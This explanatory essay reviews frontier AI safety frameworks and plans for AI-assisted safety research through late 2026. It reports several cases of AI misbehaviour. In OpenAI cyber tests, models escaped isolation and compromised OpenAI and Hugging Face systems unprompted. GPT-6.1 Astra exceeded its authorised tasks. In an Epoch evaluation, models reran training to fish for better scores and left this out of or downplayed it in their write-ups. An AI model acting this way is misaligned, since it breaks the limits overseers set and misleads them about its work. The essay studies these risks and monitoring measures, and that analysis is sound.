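Anthropic originally built a margin for error into its testing schedule. It measured progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, and planned to test after each fourfold increase. The tests were supposed to give a warning when a model was at a sixth of the danger level. If a model would become dangerous at 100 units, for example, the warning had to come at about 17. In the worst case, the company would test just below 17 units, find nothing, and test again just below 67, which still left time to act.

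This works only if testers know how far a model is from the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict this distance with its methods, and it replaced its fixed buffer with rough estimates. It had also completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and taking the best, so they may have underestimated what it could do.

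By February 2026 the main difficulty was interpreting the test results. Anthropic had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them doesn't prove that a model can help somebody make a weapon, so Anthropic couldn't argue strongly that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that developers have released stronger models by the time the results come in.

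Judgment has replaced tests in other cases too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 decision on automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 Anthropic warned investors it might not notice a significant acceleration of its own research until afterwards, then added that this had already happened.

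Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two further limits on testing for misalignment. Relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and models may recognise when they are being tested more often than the company believes. A sudden change could take a model past a threshold before the next test. If a model recognises a test, a good result may not predict how it will behave in actual use.

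In one case, the harm occurred during testing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes cybersecurity tests in which models ran with reduced safeguards to reveal their full capabilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it. Astra took no part in this, so OpenAI had not rated the models involved Critical.

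OpenAI detected Astra's ability before releasing it, so tests can still come before public use. But a framework that puts its strictest safeguards after the test depends on the test being safe. If agents can break out of a test environment, some of those safeguards have to be in place before the test.

### Are the safeguards ready?

The best evidence that safeguards can be ready comes from biology. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), for some of its models. These included classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic found that the protections were feasible at a reasonable cost and that the policy had pushed its staff to develop them. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) describes a similar sequence at OpenAI, which warned in June 2025 that its models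 were close to the High level in biology and released a model with that rating in July.

A safeguard can stop working after a company introduces it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic raised its estimate of the chemical and biological risk but still called the risk "low".

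The cybersecurity safeguards were not ready in time, and OpenAI had to stop work in August because much of it did not meet the standard that Astra's rating required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure computers.

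OpenAI had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or use of a model with tools. It now required automatic detectors to check the internal activity of its strongest models as the models generated each word fragment, in all training and tests that involved tools. The detectors had to pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough systems. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed for the activity it covered by roughly 20%.

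Astra's test results and the Hugging Face incident together prompted these changes, so the threshold was not solely responsible. The August pause was still important to the plan, because a developer whose safeguards are late can restore the intended order by stopping until they are ready. If the developer isn't willing to stop, a threshold works only when the safeguards are always on time.

Some safeguards may be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cites a report by the RAND research institute on protecting model weights from theft. RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the best-equipped state attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic has made progress on easier goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters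 on 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic's policy lists better testing of this kind among the measures for the automated-research threshold.

### Did the levels come in the expected order?

Anthropic built its first policy around a series of safety levels. It described the second and third in detail and left the fourth and above largely undefined, planning to fill them in when it knew more about the models those levels would cover. Anthropic says this was intentional. The approach assumes that the company will have enough time at each level to define the next one.

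Anthropic originally planned to apply stronger safeguards to any model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 it decided that this ability, at the level it had considered, did not require them, and reduced the threshold to a checkpoint that prompts more tests. It added a threshold for AI research instead. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to have tests for each level ready by the time it built models at the level below, explaining that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The February 2026 version of the policy no longer uses numbered levels to define future safeguards.

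OpenAI's ratings also show that capabilities in different areas advance at different rates. Its models reached the High level in biology first, in July 2025. In December that year, OpenAI was still preparing for models that might reach High in cybersecurity. Nine months later, Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity and was the first model OpenAI put at that level. A company that assumed in 2025 that biology would stay ahead would have prepared the wrong safeguards first.

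Separate thresholds for each area handle this well, because each applies whether or not the others have been reached, but they don't cover dangers outside those areas. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over failings, such as the model exceeding its authorised tasks, that fall outside the three areas in which the company's framework sets thresholds. OpenAI based that decision on other standards, and had already announced on 18 August that it would extend its approach beyond the current framework.

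### Who had a cybersecurity threshold?

OpenAI's models quickly became much better at hacking exercises. According to Axios, GPT-5 scored 27% on a "capture-the-flag" exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In these exercises, players break into deliberately weakened systems to find hidden text. A high score doesn't prove that a model can break into a bank, but the rapid increase was a useful warning. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach the High level.

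| Developer | Cybersecurity threshold when Astra's results arrived |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes; the framework had included cybersecurity since December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as one of its critical capability levels |
| Anthropic | No |

Anthropic had never had a formal cybersecurity threshold. Its older policy listed cyber operations as an ability "under active assessment", but Anthropic removed that reference in February 2026, less than six months before OpenAI's announcement. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no reason, and suggest that it may have thought cyberattacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe as it defines the term. The policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July, has no cybersecurity threshold either, and Anthropic still listed it as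 the current version on 2 December.

Anthropic has safeguards against this risk even though its framework leaves it out. An undated notice, *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, describes an expansion of the company's existing cyber protections to stop people from using its models to find new ways to break widely used encryption. But outsiders have no prior statement of which ability should trigger which measure, so they can't tell whether the company acted late.

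OpenAI's threshold served its main purpose here. Years before a model had the capabilities in question, OpenAI's staff had written down which ones they would treat as dangerous, and they did not need to know whether cybersecurity capabilities would come before biological ones. Preparation was weaker. The company had been warning about such models for eight months and still had to move work to safer computers in August.

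OpenAI also said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. Governments have a larger role than this in a threshold plan.

### Did governments act first?

Anthropic expected its own thresholds to help it persuade governments to adopt wider rules. If it found that a model could help produce biological weapons, it would adopt safeguards itself and use the finding as evidence for those rules. It hoped that governments would coordinate the response by the time models reached the highest levels, where one company could not do enough alone.

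In February 2026 Anthropic reported that this had largely not happened. Governments had passed rules on transparency, but US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had won little support at the federal level. Inconclusive tests were part of the reason, because a company that isn't sure whether its model has crossed a threshold has only weak evidence to show legislators.

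The companies disagreed about who should act first. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. A day before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules. Neither position covers the case where a model reaches a high level while the rules are still under discussion, as Astra did in August.

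The White House had become more active by late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei credits it with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also cites a White House accord that encouraged companies to give outside evaluators employee-like access. But he was still outlining what a federal law on frontier AI might contain, including limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

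Governments did act before models reached the highest levels, in that they required companies to explain their plans. But Congress had not passed a law setting safeguards for a model like Astra, and OpenAI itself decided to stop work on Astra in August.

### Does training size track danger?

A law can't easily start with a capability test, because someone first has to decide which models to test. Lawmakers have used training compute to decide. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and it doesn't depend on how well anyone designs a test. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses the same threshold.

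For an ordinary language model, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 17 trillion fragments uses about 10²⁵ FLOP, just enough for the EU's presumption.

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that bigger training runs produce more dangerous models. That was reasonable when developers improved models mainly by making them larger, but it becomes less reliable as methods improve. Anthropic's example of a normal year of progress is a threefold increase in compute and a threefold improvement in efficiency. If efficiency tripled each year, an ability that initially took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The research group Epoch AI estimated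 in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model.

Models also gain ability from computation at the time of use, which the thresholds don't count. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model did better on a mathematics contest when it had longer to reason before answering. Repeated attempts help too. If a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

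1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

This matters especially in cybersecurity, because an attacker can usually tell when an attempt has worked. OpenAI linked the rise in cyber risk to models that could operate longer on their own, and Axios says this ability could make brute-force attacks possible.

Adding the computation used to run a model to the total would not fix the threshold. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each word fragment. If 10,000 copies of the model with 100 billion weights each wrote 10 million fragments, they would use about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is only 0.2% of the EU's limit, so a group of agents could become much more capable while the total hardly changed.

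The EU law allows for some of these errors. The Commission can move a model that falls below the line into the stricter group, and the developer of a model above the line can argue that it does not belong there. Biden's order did not use one number for every danger, and set a limit a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Training compute remains an easy way to find the few developers whose models need a closer look. It is a poor measure of how strict the safeguards should be, because two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in how good they are at hacking.

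### Revision or retreat?

Companies have changed their frameworks repeatedly, and people disagree about whether this is a success or a failure. Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026. The table lists some of the main changes at Anthropic and OpenAI, with the reasons the companies gave.

| Date | Change | Effect | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic: the ability to copy itself and survive alone no longer triggers stronger safeguards | Looser | At the level considered, it did not require them |
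| October 2024 | Anthropic: new threshold for AI research | Stricter | Fast progress could outpace testing |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Misuse by many users is likelier than theft by a few employees |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: an implied promise to pause disappears, and protection against state-level theft becomes a recommendation to the industry | Looser | One company can't keep risk low if others don't follow |
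| July 2026 | Anthropic: the research threshold excludes cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing | Looser | The threshold should capture runaway acceleration |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: monitoring covers all use of Astra with tools | Stricter | Astra might have Critical cyber ability |

On the favourable reading, the design requires these changes. A threshold depends on ability rather than a date, so the company that sets it can wait for evidence and correct the details as it learns. Anthropic always described its policy as a living document. Keeping the original self-copying threshold would have wasted effort once experience showed that a model at that level was not dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard in February 2026, and that the new policy added regular risk reports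 covering both internal and public models.

Critics reply that developers weakened their promises as these became harder to keep. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers in the same month that it first had to meet the standard. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. That ability would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Two weeks later, it removed both the threshold and the requirement. In the meantime, it had published a report on the risk of sabotage, which covered some of the same issues.

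The strongest evidence for the critics is Anthropic's own explanation that the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible without collective action, and that defining them to make compliance easy would have defeated their purpose. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause. Williams and Freund add that the promise always had an exception. The first policy allowed Anthropic to relax its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second widened this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They thought a pause was unlikely even before the change, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

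Anthropic's argument about competitors is somewhat persuasive. If one careful company stops and less careful ones continue, the danger may not fall, and the careful company loses influence. The old arrangement also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold with burdensome consequences. But Anthropic could have made this argument in 2023, and it does not depend on what testers learned about models. It is a reason to doubt that any company will keep a very burdensome promise alone, however well it defines the threshold.

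On this record, the threshold definitions have held up, but the most demanding safeguards have not. OpenAI's cybersecurity definition still worked after more than two and a half years, and Anthropic's biological safeguards came into force. The promises that failed would have made a company lose its position in the race. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed one when it is obviously dangerous. He would prefer them to honour the threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, so that outsiders could rely on the commitment.

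Anthropic's policy still commits it to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The delay must last until the company can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. Zinner reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR had just judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's models were already past the threshold in July.

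On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei still considers a pause in development, which would go further, neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic had stopped promising to pause nine months earlier, and the measures listed for the threshold include neither kind of pause, so in November it did more than that part of its policy required.

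## Checking plans in which AI does safety research before it becomes dangerous

Anthropic paused releases in November so that its safety work could catch up. A more ambitious plan would have AI do much of that work. Developers would build a model good enough to speed up safety research but too weak to cause a catastrophe. They would then hold development at about that level and use the time to solve the remaining problems before building anything stronger.

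The plan therefore assumes that AI becomes useful for safety first and dangerous later, with a long enough gap between. Suppose the remaining research would take people *W* years on their own, and AI makes it *s* times faster. If *G* is the number of years between the first useful model and the first dangerous one, and *H* is how long developers hold, the plan needs

*G* + *H* ≥ *W* / *s*.

If ten years of safety work remain and AI makes it 2.5 times faster, the work takes four years. If dangerous models would otherwise arrive eighteen months after useful ones, developers have to delay them by another two and a half years. Nobody knows how much work remains, so a gap that looks ample may be much too short.

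### From superalignment to the plan of 2024

OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to work out how to align much stronger systems. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and set a four-year goal. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, so the programme never tested whether AI could do this research before it became dangerous.

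In the team's best-known experiment, a weak model labelled examples and a stronger model trained on those labels. The weak model stood in for people who have to supervise a machine more capable than they are. Researchers score such experiments by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers. For example, if the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 72% after training on the weak model's labels but would score 80% after training on correct ones, the strong model has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap. Anthropic later had nine AI agents work on the same problem in parallel, each starting from a different research direction. This was a small version of OpenAI's plan to have AI do alignment research.

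The essay *Have we already lost?* (April 2026) describes the plan as its author understood it in mid-2024. The first step was to buy time, preferably through if-then commitments and agreed red lines or, as a distant second choice, by winning the AI race with many months to spare. The second step was to build research AI and get useful work out of it. The methods for aligning or controlling it could be improvised, as long as they worked on models that made research two or three times as productive. The third step was to turn that work into technical and policy solutions. This step received the least effort, and many people hoped to "wing it".

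The essay also spells out the plan's assumptions. One was that a halt was infeasible for the time being, but that there might be enough political will for pauses once the situation became truly dangerous. Another was that people couldn't solve alignment without AI's help but could state the problems precisely enough for AI to work on them, even if AI was reliable only on tasks that are easy to specify or check.

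| Step | What people did | The author's view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy time | Backed Anthropic, voluntary commitments and tests for dangerous abilities | Many governance and policy plans failed; AI advanced faster than expected; the community lost its independence from Anthropic |
| Get useful work from AI | Developed alignment and control methods on existing models | Improvised alignment is in "a fair bit better" shape than expected |
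| Turn the work into solutions | Explored difficult approaches, such as reading a network's internal workings, that AI might take up later | Some of the more ambitious technical research has not paid off |

The author thinks the answer to the title's question is no, partly because Anthropic now seems more likely to gain and keep a lead. The essay is one person's quickly written account, and a commenter objected that other AI safety groups were working on different plans. But it suggests that people mostly carried out the plan and fell short on the part meant to lengthen the gap.

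### How much of its own research does AI do?

If AI already does a large share of AI research, the useful stage has begun. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of this research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how companies divide their computing power. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured AI's share of the research. The company drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal work records and messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. One Claude model investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and another rated AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

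Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. Claude models made these ratings, so they could all misjudge Claude's contribution in the same way. The 26% figure covers AI research in general, most of which may have nothing to do with safety.

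METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured how much AI was speeding up AI development at the company. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help.

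The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and learn from them, separately from other research skills. It used eight new AI research tasks, including selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model proposed experiments in words, and a fixed coding agent ran them on one specialised chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt set the standard.

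A model counts as twice as efficient as an expert if it needs 20 hours to match a score the expert reached in 40. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so models have recently improved mainly in how quickly they reach a good result.

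Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that a computer could score quickly and reliably. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, dropped from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts never attempted the harder version. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no component that was new to the literature in 540 submissions from 18 models, though they found none in the experts' submissions either.

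*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an evaluation in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method that people had recently developed and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

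On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for time. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Two newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still fell short of the paper's result.

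The two studies are compatible. TasteVal supplied a problem, a score and a competent programmer, while Epoch's agents had to find an idea, get it to work and judge honestly whether it worked. Epoch used only one human paper for comparison and did not test Opus 5.5 on the task. For the safety plan, the results suggest AI can already save time on problems people have set up well, but can't yet take over a research project and report on it reliably.

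### Why the order is hard to verify

The skills that help with safety research also help developers build stronger models. Someone who is good at designing experiments can use them to make a model safer or more capable, and so can an AI. Suppose that, without AI's help, dangerous models would arrive six years after useful ones and the safety work would take nine years. If AI triples the speed of both, dangerous models arrive after two years and the safety work takes three. Safety research still finishes too late, and people have less time to notice that it is behind. The plan works only if AI speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the building of stronger models, or if developers hold off on building dangerous ones.

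Outsiders can't easily see where an AI company's effort goes. Anthropic published how it divides computing power between safety and other research, but according to IT之家, it also said that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training does. A small share could therefore support a lot of safety work.

Safety results are also harder to check than benchmark scores. A developer can test a coding model by running its code, but to show that a model won't deceive people when the stakes are high, researchers have to rule out behaviour that may never appear in a test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to TasteVal, had models choose between two AI safety research proposals at a time. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Human agreement was about 77%, but only after researchers discussed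 their disagreements and the team kept just the judgments they were strongly confident in. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter said it was uncertain how well good judgment on checkable problems would carry over to problems that are hard to check.

Slow checking limits how much AI can help. If people have to do 30% of the work themselves, because it consists of checking, and AI makes the other 70% ten times faster, research as a whole goes

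1 / (0.3 + 0.7/10) ≈ 2.7

times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could not raise that above 3.3. The 2024 plan hoped for a factor of two or three, which is achievable on these figures, but exaggerated write-ups like those in Epoch's test would add to the checking.

The start of the dangerous stage is no easier to date. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, even if they were already past the automated-research threshold. Weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra at its highest level for cybersecurity. If that ability counts as dangerous, AI became dangerous almost as soon as it began leading a sizeable share of research. If only the ability to escape human control counts, the dangerous stage may not have begun.

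### The case for the plan

Supporters can point to the summer of 2026, when AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and outside reviewers still judged the catastrophic risk to be low. Their plans don't require inventive AI, because much safety work is running experiments, building monitors and looking for ways around filters. Anthropic had already automated the search for ways around its biological weapons filters. Models are also improving at everyday research decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test on difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

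Supporters also argue that developers can lengthen the gap. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. This is close to the "hold" in the original plan. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss figures. He also warned that loss leaves out any gains from post-training, so a company that relied on it alone could stay under the limit while its models became much better at research.

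The hold would also have to begin soon enough. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation rests on two or three points on a steep curve, which is weak evidence for a date. But if AI did improve itself without people, Anthropic is unsure whether anyone could still solve alignment. It fears that rare failures could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*).

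A controlled trial could show whether the gap exists. Safety researchers would work on open problems, some with a new model and some without, and other researchers would check the results without knowing which ones were produced with the model. If outside evaluators already consider the first model that doubles the rate of sound results able to cause a catastrophe despite its safeguards, then AI did not become useful first, and there was never a safe level at which to hold. If the useful model comes earlier, its date at least gives a starting point for measuring *G*. Such a trial would take months, so a developer that waits to start one until a model is obviously useful may have built the next model before it gets the answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

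## Writing a safety plan that survives a wrong order

People who write safety plans usually have to decide what their staff will build before anyone knows which danger will come first. They have to guess, but they can limit the damage if they guess wrong.

### One team and three dangers

In a hypothetical example, a company has one safety team and expects danger A in month 6, danger B in month 12 and danger C in month 18. Each danger needs its own safeguard, which takes the team six months to build. If the team works in the forecast order, it finishes each safeguard just as its danger is due.

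Suppose the dangers arrive in reverse order, with C in month 6 and A in month 18. The table adds up the months each danger goes without a finished safeguard.

| How the team works | Gaps if the forecast is right | Gaps if the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Builds A, B and C in turn | 0 | 12 |
| Builds A, then switches to whichever danger has arrived | 0 | 12 |
| Works on all three at once | 18 | 18 |
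| Builds a shared half first, then the rest of A, B and C in turn | 0 | 6 |
| Builds a shared half first, then the rest of A, then switches | 0 | 3 |

If the team keeps to its schedule, it finishes C's safeguard in month 18, 12 months late. If it switches to C in month 6, it finishes C's safeguard in month 12 and B's in month 18, so each is 6 months late and the total delay is still 12 months. Switching is worthwhile if C is more dangerous than B, or if one long gap is worse than two short ones.

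Working on all three safeguards at once delays every one until month 18. The first danger to arrive then goes 12 months without a safeguard, and the second goes six. The company faces these 18 months of gaps even if its forecast was right, and they exceed the gaps it would face if it built the safeguards one at a time in the wrong order. Even a team that knows nothing about the order in which the dangers will arrive should build one safeguard at a time, which leaves an average of eight months of gaps across the six possible orders.

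This result assumes that a half-built safeguard is useless. If protection grows steadily as the team works, splitting its time leaves the equivalent of five months without protection, whichever order the systems arrive in. Building the safeguards one at a time in the forecast order leaves no months without protection if the forecast is right and the equivalent of nine if the order is reversed. If those are the only two possibilities, splitting is better only when the reversed order is more than about 56% likely.

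Shared work helps under either assumption. Suppose half of each safeguard is common to all three. The team builds that half once, in three months, then spends three more months on each danger, finishing in 12 months instead of 18. The first three months of work are also useful whichever danger comes first. In the reversed order, C's safeguard is six months late if the team keeps to its planned order, and three months late if it switches to C.

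To avoid a gap whatever order the dangers arrive in, the team must finish everything before the first one arrives. It would have to start 12 months earlier without shared work, or six months earlier with it.

### Shared safeguards first

Some safeguards work against several dangers. OpenAI introduced its protections for Astra because of cybersecurity, but they would also help contain a model that deceived its developers. Another candidate is an off switch. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A company can use the switch whether its model is attacking a network or helping somebody grow a virus, but not on a stolen copy running elsewhere.

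At best, a company that builds these measures first is partly ready for dangers it never forecast. But general measures are rarely enough on their own. A monitor that watches for odd behaviour doesn't replace a filter for questions about pathogens, and a team that keeps improving the monitor may never build the filter. Because the safeguard is shared, a blind spot in the monitor also halves the protection against all three dangers in the example.

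Staff can tell that the approach is failing if each new danger takes as much new work as the last, because that means little of the work was shared. A more urgent sign is the same fault appearing in several unrelated incidents.

### Triggers that work in any sequence

Separate thresholds work in any order, but they don't help with a danger that nobody listed.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill on the most advanced AI models. Its July 2026 text, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, which must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which a model does something on a list that begins with helping to develop or release weapons such as chemical and biological ones. The definition would exclude the same number of deaths caused in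 a way not on the list, as well as ten separate attacks that each destroyed $200 million of property.

In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Legislators can still amend a bill at that stage, but once it is law, they may take years to add a danger it omits.

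A catch-all clause avoids the wait if it describes the harm without specifying how it must come about. For instance, a company's plan might let its head of safety suspend any model that could plausibly kill 50 people by any means. The suspension would end after 30 days unless the board confirmed it. The outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, includes a similar power for government. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

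Under a catch-all clause, a developer can't know in advance what will count, and an official could misuse the power against a company the government dislikes. Short time limits and written reasons reduce that risk. The triggers need rewriting if staff keep making their most important safety decisions outside the plan, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Frequent use of the catch-all clause also means the list is out of date.

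### Reviews on fixed dates

A scheduled review makes people look for new dangers even when no trigger has fired. Anthropic, which replaced its fixed safety levels with regular risk reports, has committed to publishing one every three to six months. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have required developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

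A danger that appears at a random time goes unreviewed for half the review interval on average, which is six months with annual reviews and about six weeks with quarterly ones. At the recent rate in the TasteVal tests, leading models' efficiency at research would rise sixteenfold in a year. Annual reviews are therefore too slow to be the main defence, and they work better alongside reviews triggered by events such as a serious incident or a new model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a duty triggered in this way, which requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model.

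Reviews take up the time of the people who would otherwise build safeguards. They are also easy to do badly, because a company usually reviews itself. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. If several reviews in a row change nothing, and staff make all the urgent changes between reviews, the reviews have become a formality.

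### Rules for developers

Lawmakers can also attach duties to the company that builds a model. These duties can apply before anyone chooses a use for the model, so they avoid the difficulty the EU had with intended purpose, and they don't require a forecast of which ability comes first.

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's requirements vary with the size of the developer. The earlier draft defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, according to a Roll Call story on ArcaMax. The July bill required risk management frameworks, registration with the government and a yearly independent audit.

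By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who examines the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
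| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
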